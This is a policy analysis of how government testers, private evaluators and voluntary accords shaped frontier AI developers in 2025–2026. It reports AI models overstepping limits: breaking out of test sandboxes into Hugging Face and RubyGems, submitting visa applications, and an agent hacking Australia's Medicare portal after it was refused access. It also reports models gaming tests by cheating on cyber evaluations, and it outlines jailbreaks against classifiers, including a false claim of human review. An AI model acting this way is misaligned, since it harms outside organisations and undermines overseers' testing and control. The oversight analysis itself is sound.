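Test results can overstate or understate a model's ability. UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work* records the institute's July 2026 report that models had cheated in all of its tests of cyber ability, so a high score may reflect cheating. The institute also found that models solved harder tasks when testers let them use more computing power, so a low score may only mean that the testers stopped too soon.

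Testers report flaws in safeguards directly to the developer, and they have good reason not to publish working attacks. The British institute publishes some of its research but shares much of it only with certain government agencies and companies. Outsiders can therefore see only part of what the institute advised and how the companies responded.

### The British institute

The British institute has about 100 employees and £360 million in government funding. Its staff come from intelligence agencies, universities and AI companies. Most can earn up to £145,000 a year, which is high for a government job, but The New York Times reports that many turned down multimillion-dollar pay packages in industry.

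The institute had begun testing models before release by early 2024. Late that year, it and its US counterpart jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. It expanded its partnership with Google DeepMind in December 2025 and announced one with Microsoft in May 2026. By the end of 2025 it had studied more than 30 frontier systems, and it reported finding vulnerabilities in every system it had tested. But companies do not tell its researchers how they train their leading models.

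The British institute depends on AI companies for access, but it has published at least some findings that were unwelcome to them. In September 2026 it reported that, in simulations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorized software supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models had. This suggests that the institute is willing to embarrass a company it relies on, though it doesn't rule out softer wording elsewhere.

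The institute has also started to give broader advice. In October 2026 it set out the technical practices it thought frontier developers most urgently needed. This kind of advice is closer to a financial council's recommendation than a list of flaws is, but companies have had little time to act on it. The institute has had safety problems of its own. In July 2026, AI agents took unauthorized action against real people and organizations during one of its tests.

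### Changes the companies confirm

On 12 September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic both published accounts of their work with the two institutes. These accounts are the most detailed public record of what government testers changed.

The British institute sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports of vulnerabilities. OpenAI responded to some by changing its products, and to others by correcting its policy enforcement or retraining the classifiers that detect dangerous requests. It also closed gaps that had let harmful material in or out without triggering its moderation system. The institute could find such flaws faster than an ordinary attacker because OpenAI had switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts and let testers read the reasoning of its safety monitors.

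The US center found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which can use a computer and websites on a customer's behalf. The center's experts first thought that attackers could not exploit the flaws. They then combined the flaws with a technique for hijacking AI agents, and the attack worked about half the time. It could have let a skilled attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the customer on other websites. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

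Anthropic gave US CAISI and UK AISI several versions of its Constitutional Classifiers, a system for stopping prompts that get around a model's safeguards (jailbreaks). Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes one attack that worked by falsely claiming that a human had already reviewed the material. Anthropic patched that weakness. The testers also found a universal jailbreak, which hid the exchange from the classifiers and worked for many different harmful requests. In response, Anthropic restructured its safeguards to deal with the whole class of attack.

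### What the institutes report

More generally, the British institute's trends report found that two models released six months apart differed 40-fold in the expert effort needed to break their safeguards against certain malicious requests. Safeguards can therefore improve quickly, but the institute's testing was only one possible cause. OpenAI mentions more than 5,000 hours of testing in three other campaigns, and Anthropic also pays members of the public who find flaws.

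Xander Davies, who leads the British red team, told The New York Times that companies try to fix the problems his team finds and then report back. OpenAI says the institute believes OpenAI's safeguards became substantially stronger during their work together. By the end, finding a universal attack took sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings, so OpenAI would probably have noticed and banned a real attacker.

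The US center has made similar claims, but they add little independent support. NIST cites "concrete security improvements" at OpenAI and Anthropic, then refers readers to the companies' own posts. UK AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* also introduces those posts. Several official pages therefore rely largely on accounts by two companies that wanted to present the partnerships as a success. The companies chose which examples to publish, and OpenAI did not say how many British reports led to no change.

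### How the fixes fare on the four tests

| | OpenAI's fixes after British reports | ChatGPT Agent flaws found by the US center | Anthropic's restructured safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Change** | Yes, after at least some reports | Yes | Yes |
| **Cost** | Undisclosed | Probably low; fixed in one business day | Undisclosed, but probably more than a simple patch |
| **Timing** | Testing began before both launches | After launch | Unclear; testers found flaws before and after launch |
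| **Tracing** | Strong for individual flaws | Strong | Strong |

These cases link outsiders' work to a resulting change more clearly than almost anything in the financial councils' records. The testers showed the company a particular flaw, and the company confirmed that it fixed the flaw because of their work. The company might have learned of the flaw later from someone else, but an attacker could have used it by then.

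For many of the repairs, the net cost of complying (C in the earlier inequality) was probably close to zero or negative. Restructuring a safeguard takes engineers' time, and a stricter filter may annoy customers by blocking harmless requests, but a company that sells an AI agent has an obvious commercial interest in stopping criminals from taking it over. The companies would therefore probably have made many of these repairs without any threat of regulation, so the record doesn't show whether they would make expensive changes when asked.

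Stronger evidence would be a company that shelved a profitable model because an institute advised it to. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic describes such a case in its account or mentions postponing a launch because of an institute's findings. The New York Times profile contains no such case either. The institutes may never have asked a company to shelve a model, since the British institute's founding paper left release decisions to others. They could also have made such a request without it becoming public.

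In April 2026, Anthropic announced its Mythos model but did not make it public. This was a much larger sacrifice than repairing a filter, but the reported reason was the company's own fear that Mythos could find and exploit security flaws in networks around the world. The British institute was the only government body outside the United States with access for safety testing, and it published its findings six days after the announcement. It may have influenced the company privately beforehand, but there is no public evidence that it did.

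### Three names for the US center

The US institute began as the AI Safety Institute under President Biden and signed its first testing agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024. In 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The center later renegotiated both agreements to reflect the administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk, a news site about government technology. In May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, so its agreements covered most of the leading American developers.

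The center's mandate had shifted too. In a March 2026 presentation, NIST (2026) listed five areas of work: AI adoption across the US economy, support for American AI abroad, competition with China, secure deployment, and protecting American AI from adversaries. Testing for dangers fits under the last two but was no longer the center's main stated purpose.

The center took its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after the federal government decided to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Terrill (2026) reports in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon* that some experts consider the new term more aspirational than accurate.

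NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* tells the center to focus on "demonstrable risks", such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. That focus makes sense for a small staff, although it may leave out dangers that nobody can yet demonstrate. The center must also guard American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments, which may make it awkward for the center to publish evidence that this technology needs more regulation.

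The center also lost political standing in 2026. A person familiar with the matter told Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) that the center had to take down its announcement of the May agreements soon after publishing it, while the White House worked on an executive order about AI. The order, issued in June, gave the center no role in the government's new voluntary testing arrangements, even though the center had been testing models for longer than the agencies that were given roles.

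The center's leadership also kept changing. Its director lost the job within days of being hired in April, and his successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*). The head of NIST then became acting director while keeping his existing job.

In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior officials at the testing agency would move to the White House. They would answer to Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House science office, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. About six months earlier, the commerce secretary had reportedly invited both men to help manage the agency.

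The Associated Press also reported in November that the White House arrangement was informal, citing two former officials who asked for anonymity to protect current staff. Critics feared that the White House might alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring the center more attention and money. The center's budget is only $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's.

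Both views are plausible. A company may take a tester more seriously if the tester reports to the White House, but the public has less reason to trust a finding that political staff could have changed.

By August, members of Congress were asking why the center had stopped publishing safety reports on particular AI systems. It still publishes guidance. A draft on how to measure what AI adds to people's abilities is open for comment until February 2027, according to NIST. The center has also issued practices for responding to incidents during training and testing. Such guidance can help other testers, but it puts no public pressure on a developer whose model has performed badly.

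### Private evaluators inside the companies

Private groups have tested models for years. OpenAI has supported independent tests of early versions since GPT-4 and lets outside teams use their own methods. In 2026 several companies gave one of these groups much deeper access.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, ran a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in February and March 2026. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and to the unedited reasoning they write before answering. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) says that, unless otherwise noted, its conclusions did not depend on anything the companies had made METR remove.

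Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team would have access much like an employee's. The company had just signed a White House accord that included a pledge to work with outside evaluators. It argued that it could not publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help criminals or competitors, but that evaluators could examine the evidence and publish their conclusions. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026), the team has six members and Anthropic cannot veto their reports. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and narrower rights to publish.

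An evaluator's right to publish is less useful if the company can redact the evidence. In November, METR assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR was free to share its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that the evaluators could disclose that there were redactions and whether their findings depended on the redacted material. Readers therefore knew they had to take much of the analysis on trust.

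The assessment still revealed something that Anthropic's public statements had not. In August the company said that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, explains that the private version was less certain. Its central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative, a correction it could not have made from the public report alone.

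OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute in 2025 that private groups such as METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs provided an extra check on the most important risks. It said it reported their findings "where possible and relevant" in its system cards, the documents it publishes about new models. Under that wording, OpenAI decides which findings to include.

| | Access | Publication and redaction |
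|---|---|---|
| **British institute** | Prototype safeguards and models without guardrails, but no information on how companies train leading models | Publishes some results and shares others only with certain agencies and companies |
| **US center** | Models with safeguards reduced or removed | Stopped publishing safety reports on particular systems in 2026, but still issues guidance |
| **METR at Anthropic** | Similar to an employee's | Publishes without a company veto; Anthropic can redact non-public information |
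| **Outside testers of OpenAI's o3** | Early versions and the final candidates for launch | OpenAI reports findings in its system cards where it considers this possible and relevant |

METR may therefore see more of Anthropic's internal work than the British government does. But state institutes can draw on intelligence agencies' knowledge of real attackers and privately warn ministers about findings too dangerous to publish.

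Critics doubt that METR can restrain the company it examines. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR has too few staff and too many personal connections to Anthropic, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research center that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to withdraw if it were subject to the rules for financial auditors.

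The strongest point is that a company can revoke an evaluator's access, and this also applies to the state institutes, whose access is voluntary. Anthropic has compared the METR team to the examiners who work inside large banks, but a bank cannot dismiss its examiners. Anthropic also chose its evaluator, as factories in Gujarat chose their auditors before the trial there. Ending the arrangement after a critical report would embarrass Anthropic, which gives METR some protection, but nobody yet knows whether that would be enough.

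METR has already influenced how Anthropic describes its risks. In May 2026 it published a review of the section on automated AI research in the company's February risk report, then updated the review in anticipation of changes to that section. METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise the public version similarly. A more accurate risk report is useful to regulators and customers, but correcting one costs a company much less than withdrawing a model.

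## Voluntary review and safety pledges in the United States

METR can work inside Anthropic only as long as Anthropic consents, and the US government's arrangements with AI developers depend on similar consent. Two presidents have obtained safety promises from the companies, and officials have asked to examine new models before release, without announcing a penalty for refusal. But the government has many other powers over these companies, so when a company agrees, the quality of the advice may matter less than who is giving it.

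### The 2023 commitments

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight commitments to the Biden White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. They promised to test their models for dangers and let outsiders test them, share what they learned with governments and each other, and protect unreleased model weights from theft. They also promised to reward people who reported flaws, help the public recognize AI-generated content, publish their models' abilities and limits, study risks to society, and apply AI to problems such as climate change and cancer. The companies intended to keep these promises until regulations on the same subjects came into force.

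At first the commitments covered only models more powerful overall than any already released, including GPT-4. A company well behind the leaders might never have built such a model. When the second group of companies joined, the White House changed the test to cover models more powerful than the company's own best.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) checked what the 16 companies had done by the end of 2024. They divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, using the original wording. The promise to protect model weights, for example, became three questions about whether the company had cybersecurity practices for its weights, had a program to detect insider threats, and limited access to the staff who needed it. The researchers used only material the companies had published. A company scored one point on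 a question if its documents showed that it had done what the question asked, and zero if the documents were inadequate or missing.

The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and Apple lowest, at 13 percent. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, took the top six places, each scoring at least 60 percent. Protection of model weights was the weakest area, with an average of 17 percent. Eleven companies, including Meta and Nvidia, scored zero on it, so the other five averaged a little over 50 percent.

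A company could score low without breaking its promise. Only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything, and they have good reason not to describe how they protect their weights from theft. Some of the 16 companies did little model development, so they had few weights to protect. The 17 percent is therefore better evidence that companies disclosed little than that their security was poor.

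The high scores are also hard to interpret because companies could apparently earn points for things they did before signing. The search for evidence went back to the start of 2023, six months before the first companies signed. One question was whether the company advanced AI safety research, which several leading developers were doing before the White House asked. The European board's assessors refused to give Denmark credit for mortgage measures that came before the board's advice. Without a similar rule, the scores don't measure how much the commitments changed what companies did.

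Wang and colleagues mainly blame the design of the commitments. The White House created no way to monitor the promises or inform the public about progress. The researchers recommend precise wording, commitments suited to each kind of company, and evidence that the public can check. A company could, for instance, publish a report six months after signing that lists what it did for each commitment and says whether the commitment changed its behavior. President Trump later revoked Biden's executive order on AI, but nobody withdrew the companies' commitments.

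### Executive Order 14409

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, after postponing an earlier version in May. That version had allowed 90 days for the government's voluntary review of a model, according to Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026). The final order allowed 30, which Politico called a victory for the industry. The order, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets out how the review should work:

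1. **Benchmark:** Federal agencies develop a classified way of measuring how capable AI models are at advanced cyber tasks. They also decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
2. **Designation:** A developer can ask whether a model it is still building qualifies. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, after consulting other security officials and the president's science adviser.
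3. **Access:** The developer can let the government examine a qualifying model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
4. **Partners:** The developer and the government can choose those partners together, partly to strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure.

The definition covers only cyber ability, so a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was poor at hacking would not be a covered frontier model. For such a model, the government would have to rely on other arrangements, such as the US testing center's agreements with developers.

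The cut from 90 days to 30 matters more for repairing safeguards than for measuring what a model can do. A month may be long enough for measurement, but the British institute and OpenAI spent more than three months in 2025 testing and repairing the company's biological safeguards. The 30 days are also a maximum, so a developer could offer a week. However, the period ends when trusted partners get the model, which may be some time before the public does.

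The order gives nobody the power to block a release, and this part of it cannot be used to create mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models. It also has no comply-or-explain rule, so officials who find a danger don't have to make a recommendation, and the developer doesn't have to answer one. By contrast, the order told the civilian cybersecurity agency to issue binding directives to other federal agencies within 30 days. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* lists 2 July as the deadline for a new clearinghouse, which was supposed to coordinate finding software flaws and distributing fixes.

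Companies may still feel some pressure to take part. The law firm Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) describes the order as a voluntary framework with mandatory implications. It also notes that an intelligence agency decides which models qualify, rather than a civilian body such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology. If a company skipped the review and criminals then used its model in a major cyberattack, the company would have to defend its decision to Congress and its customers. In the earlier inequality, the order raises R, the loss of reputation from refusing, even though it creates no binding measure.

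The order added little to what some companies had already agreed to do. In May, Google and Microsoft had agreed to give the government access to models for national security purposes, as the Washington Examiner noted. Their participation would therefore be weak evidence that the order changed anything.

### A framework the public could not read

The agencies had 60 days to design the framework. On 4 August the White House reviewed it with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) describes it as a new voluntary framework that allows the government to review frontier models. *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that, as of that day, the White House had no plans to publish it. Only a select group of companies would know the details.

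There is a good argument for keeping the benchmark itself secret, since a developer that knew the exact tests could train its model to do badly on them and so avoid designation, and the tests might give attackers ideas. This doesn't justify hiding the procedure, because the public could know how long a review takes, who sees the results and what happens when officials object without learning anything useful about hacking.

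Nolan also reports that smaller AI developers were unhappy with the secrecy. A small company that hasn't seen the framework can ask the government whether its model qualifies, but it can't plan around a threshold it doesn't know. This gives an advantage to the large companies that attended the meeting, even though the policy was meant to avoid burdening the industry.

Secrecy also weakens the reputational pressure that is supposed to make voluntary arrangements work. If outsiders don't know which models officials asked to see, a company can refuse without embarrassment and may get no credit for cooperating fully. Nobody outside the government and the companies can calculate even a crude participation rate like the one Wang and colleagues produced for the 2023 commitments.

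### The accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026 Trump and executives from six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI, which is part of Elon Musk's SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon, which had made the 2023 commitments, were not among them. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of control that companies training and deploying frontier models should establish:

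- **Internal controls:** The company monitors a model's abilities and behavior during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and makes sure that it does not break into other systems.
- **An internal team:** Staff check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- **An outside auditor or evaluator:** An independent body assesses whether the controls are working.
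- **A board committee:** Independent directors receive reports from the other three layers and make sure that the company deals with what they find.

This resembles the way listed companies check their accounts, with internal controls, internal and external auditors, and an audit committee. Financial auditors can check a balance sheet against accounting rules, but AI auditors have no comparable standard for deciding whether a model is under control. The signatories only agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices. Each company would also hire its own auditor, as the factories in Gujarat did before the trial there.

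The accord creates no new regulatory requirements and has no penalties, though its text leaves open the possibility of turning the measures into laws or regulations later. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told reporters the accord was only "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, treated it as the companies accepting responsibility for safety.

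The companies also had reasons of their own to sign. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organizations' systems without permission. OpenAI and Meta had disclosed similar incidents. After such incidents, a company would probably want better controls whatever the White House thought, and a public ceremony let it announce them alongside its competitors.

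A shared commitment can be useful even if each company was already willing to accept outside audits. Audits cost money and may reveal embarrassing problems, so a company may hesitate to go first. If all six start together, none is at a disadvantage to the others. Developers that did not sign, including those outside the United States, could still move faster.

### The task force and its deadlines

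Five days after the signing, Trump announced a task force on AI, which his administration calls the Super Intelligence Force. The director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission would lead it, according to *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026). The chairman's role may matter because the commission can sue companies that deceive consumers. A company that falsely claimed in public to have had an audit might therefore be sued, but for the false claim, not for declining the audit.

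The task force acted before its first formal meeting. It was responding to an incident in which, according to a State Department spokesman, an Anthropic model submitted visa applications during testing (Gold, 2026, *Trump AI directive sparks questions*). The task force told developers to report such incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). This language was unusually threatening for an advisory body, and the accord gave the task force no penalty to impose.

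On 15 October the task force adopted its charter, which started a 120-day work period ending in mid-February 2027. It asked the president's council of science and technology advisers to report on three areas: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biological and other technology with both peaceful and harmful uses, and the control of AI models. *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) describes the questions before the task force as "extremely thorny", and 120 days is a short time to answer them.

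The accord contained no dates. On 3 December the task force and the companies agreed on some, which the White House then published. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists five. The last column shows what outsiders will be able to learn from each.

| Deadline | What each company should do | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|
| **31 December 2026** | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Whether a team exists, but probably not whether it can stop a launch |
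| **31 December 2026** | Hire an external auditor | The auditor's name, if the company announces it |
| **31 December 2026** | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | The roadmap, and later whether the company kept to it |
| **31 January 2027** | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | Little, unless the company or its auditor publishes them |
| **31 January 2027** | Aim to have a committee of independent directors meet and check that the company is complying | Whether the committee met, if the company says so |

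As of 8 December 2026, none of these deadlines had passed. The government had obtained signatures, dates and a promise of a report from its science advisers. It could not yet show that any company had changed how it trains or releases a model because of the accord.

Some of the tasks will also be easy to complete. The accord accepts an "auditor or evaluator", so Anthropic may be able to meet the deadline for an external audit by counting its existing arrangement with METR. Large developers already have staff who work on safety, and a company could satisfy the first item by giving some of them a new title. Downs and colleagues' warning about treaties applies here, since six companies that meet every deadline may have agreed only to things they were already doing.

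The later deadlines are even less demanding. Each company can write its own minimum standards, so a lax company could comply by setting lax ones. Companies only have to "aim" to hold a board meeting, so one that doesn't hold it hasn't clearly failed. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, although their findings would be the most valuable part of the arrangement.

Still, the accord improves on the 2023 commitments in two of the ways Wang and colleagues recommended. Its tasks are more specific, and it applies mainly to companies that train the leading models. The new dates also make it possible to say when a company is late. The weak point is again public evidence. Auditors report to the company's own directors, and nothing in the accord's four layers or the new dates requires anyone to publish the audit findings.

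The first useful test will come when an auditor concludes that a company's controls don't work. If the company then postpones a launch to repair them, the accord will have led to a bigger sacrifice than setting up a new committee. If the company launches anyway and the task force does nothing, other signatories will know they can do the same. The government's reaction to an openly missed deadline would also show how seriously it takes promises it has called morally binding.

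### The request to pause cryptography research

A dispute over encryption is a rarer kind of evidence because officials reportedly asked companies to stop something they wanted to do. While testing unreleased models, researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, and the companies told the government. According to Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, the New York Times then reported that the NSA had asked both companies to halt this research. Any further work was supposed to go to a small team that coordinated closely with the agency.

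Accounts of the request conflict. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) also reports that the administration asked developers to pause, and adds that it was unclear whether all of them did. Intelligence officials feared that China could steal the work and use it to break encryption. But on 8 December the NSA disputed reports that it had asked for a pause (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). Officials may have raised concerns that the companies understood as a request and the agency did not, or the newspapers' sources may have overstated what happened.

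The two companies replied on 5 December in a joint statement published by Anthropic (2026). They neither confirmed the request nor announced a pause. The statement separates fairly clearly what they were willing to do from what they were not:

| They agreed to | They defended |
|---|---|
| Restrict access to the findings and withhold their methods | Testing models' ability to break encryption before release |
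| Consult the government on what to disclose and when | Legitimate research in general, because slowing it would not stop adversaries |
| Add safeguards against their models helping to develop new attacks | |

The companies also brought forward the replacement of their own encryption by several years, to the first half of 2027. They are moving to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist quantum computers and relies on different mathematics that does not have these weaknesses. The change is costly, and the NSA had called on everyone to make it, but the companies had strong reasons of their own to act quickly because they knew better than almost anyone how weak the old methods were.

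Both companies probably also lost something by withholding the methods, because they publish their mathematical achievements to attract researchers and customers, and this one would have been among the most famous. But publishing a way to attack bank encryption would have brought terrible publicity and possibly lawsuits, so it is hard to say how much the government's advice added to what the companies would have done on their own.

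They appear to have accepted only the parts of the request that also protected them. They publicly argued against giving up the research, which would have hurt them most. If they did pause in private, the evidence for the government's influence would be much stronger, but neither company has said that it paused.

### Advice or power

More surprisingly, VandeHei writes in his article that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and sometimes slows them down, and that the administration "has rejected or pulled back several models". He compares this to a secret regulatory regime. He does not name the models, the companies or his sources, and one article is weak evidence for such a large claim. If he is right, these would be the most burdensome changes that AI developers are known to have made after a nominally voluntary government review.

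The claim is hard to reconcile with the executive order, which provides no authority to reject a model. The companies may have held models back after officials objected, in which case "rejected" loosely describes advice that the companies followed. Or officials may have threatened to use other powers. The order leaves agencies' existing legal authority intact, and the government already controls some technology exports and decides which AI products its own departments buy. Developers know the government can make their business harder, even if the order contains no threat.

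The officials who ask companies to cooperate also hold some of these powers. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force that collects the companies' promises. He also oversees the intelligence agencies, including the NSA, whose director decides which models count as covered frontier models. The European board excludes members of national governments, but in the American arrangement the same officials both advise and hold power, which probably makes companies respond to them faster.

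VandeHei considers the NSA the only federal agency with the staff and expertise to test leading models and deal with an encryption crisis. He calls the cooperation smart and proactive, with some justification. Companies reported a dangerous discovery promptly, at least two of them kept it confidential for months, and the government warned the public to replace old encryption before anyone is known to have exploited the flaws. A regulator that punished companies for such discoveries might have learned about them later.

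The drawback is that nobody else can check how officials use this influence. A company can normally ask for the reasons behind a licensing decision and go to court, as MetLife did against the US financial council. If an official makes a discreet phone call instead, the company may not know whether it has been given advice or an order. Officials could use such calls to hold back a dangerous model, but also to favor one developer over another or delay a model for political reasons, and the public couldn't tell the difference.

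Congress put less pressure on the signatories than the accord's reference to future laws suggests. Trump had just resisted calls for new AI safety rules, and the June order included a promise not to stifle innovation with burdensome regulation. A company in September 2026 therefore had little reason to think that refusing to sign would lead him to approve a law. The low chance of new legislation may explain why the public promises required so little of companies. The pressure behind the private requests may have been much greater, but outsiders can't measure it without knowing what officials asked for, which companies refused and what happened to them afterwards.

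## Whether the lessons from finance apply to frontier AI

The American officials who advise AI companies also hold other powers over them, which may be why the companies listen. Financial councils benefit from something similar, since the regulators they advise can already give orders to banks. The case for copying these councils starts from the costly changes their advice has probably helped to bring about, such as the extra capital that Dutch banks hold against mortgages. It then assumes that frontier AI resembles finance in the ways that made those changes possible. That assumption breaks down into five premises:

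| Premise | Finance | Frontier AI in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Backstop:** someone can force the addressee to act | Bank regulators can | The EU can in some cases; US state laws mostly require disclosure |
| **Information:** the council can see the danger | Banks file standard data on a schedule | Companies choose most of what outsiders see |
| **Measurement:** the council can check whether anyone followed its advice | Capital ratios have common definitions | Developers and testers have no agreed scale |
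| **Speed:** advice arrives in time | Risks often build up over years | New models appear within months |
| **Competition:** the addressee can afford to comply | Rivals often face the same rule | Rivals, including Chinese ones, may ignore the advice |

### Binding law behind the advice

The nearest AI equivalent of a bank regulator is the European Commission's AI Office, which gained enforcement powers under the EU's AI Act on 2 August 2026. It can demand access to frontier models, but its evaluation unit had only 36 staff, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The Office can also ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model on the EU market (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). The Commission can fine a company up to 3 percent of its yearly sales.

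The AI Office's first cases show what binding powers add. In July OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped onto the internet and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic then reported similar break-ins by its own models. Both companies voluntarily gave the office documents. The office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report summarized by Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. An advisory council could only have asked again or complained in public.

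But the AI Act exempts research, and the break-ins happened during tests. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the act is "product legislation" about placing things on the market, so it is unclear how the office's powers apply to models still in testing. The Commission, however, says a developer's duties last from the start of a model's main training run until its retirement. The exemption may also be a weaker defense for the Hugging Face attack, because customers may already have had access to one of the models involved. OpenAI's account, quoted in KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, names GPT-5.6 Sol alongside a more capable "pre-release model", which suggests that Sol was already available.

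Even a clear legal duty doesn't guarantee compliance. Soares reports that Brussels has acknowledged that OpenAI didn't file a report required by the act after a May incident, in which its models escaped from a test and interacted with RubyGems, a public software library. By 6 December, the Commission was still assessing replies from OpenAI and Anthropic about the later break-ins. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that formal investigations could open that month or in January.

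California's backstop is weaker. Its frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026 and requires major developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them (Fortune, 2026). The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, according to the law firm O'Melveny. For a company at the law's threshold of $500 million in annual revenue, that is at most 0.2 percent of revenue per violation.

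Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, but the law excludes safety evaluations like the one OpenAI was running when its models attacked Hugging Face. At an August hearing, a state official said the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. The attorney general has announced an investigation into it anyway.

SB 53 requires companies to follow the safety frameworks they write, which gives them a reason to promise less. In February a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of releasing a model without safeguards that its framework required. An advisory council could still use the law by persuading a company to add a safeguard to its framework, which the attorney general could then enforce for as long as the company left it there.

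New York (through its RAISE Act) and Illinois have also passed laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that both states' requirements are stronger than California's.

Federal law is harder to predict. Congress has been deadlocked, and the Trump administration has tried to stop states from acting alone. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, wants a national law with mandatory safety standards and a way to pause development, and he thinks it could come in early 2027, after the new Congress arrives. Any bill would need President Trump's signature or two-thirds majorities in both houses. A company that expects Congress to replace the state laws with something milder has a reason to wait before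 following advice.

### Information and the Medicare breach

Banks send their supervisors standard figures on a schedule, whether or not anything has gone wrong. AI companies mostly decide for themselves what to disclose and when. An incident in Australia shows how long this can leave a government uninformed.

In June 2026 an internal OpenAI agent, running without the usual safeguards of public models, was researching medical spending. It tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then hacked into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records or personal information. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) draws on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled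 in parliament to reconstruct what happened next:

| Date in Australia | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| **19 June** | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| **12 August** | OpenAI's security team has documented the breach by this date | 54 |
| **10 September** | OpenAI emails a government inbox for security tips from the public | 83 |
| **11 September** | Staff find the email in a daily check | 84 |
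| **15 September** | The agency confirms that the portal has a security flaw | 88 |
| **About 19 September** | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute have been told | 92 |

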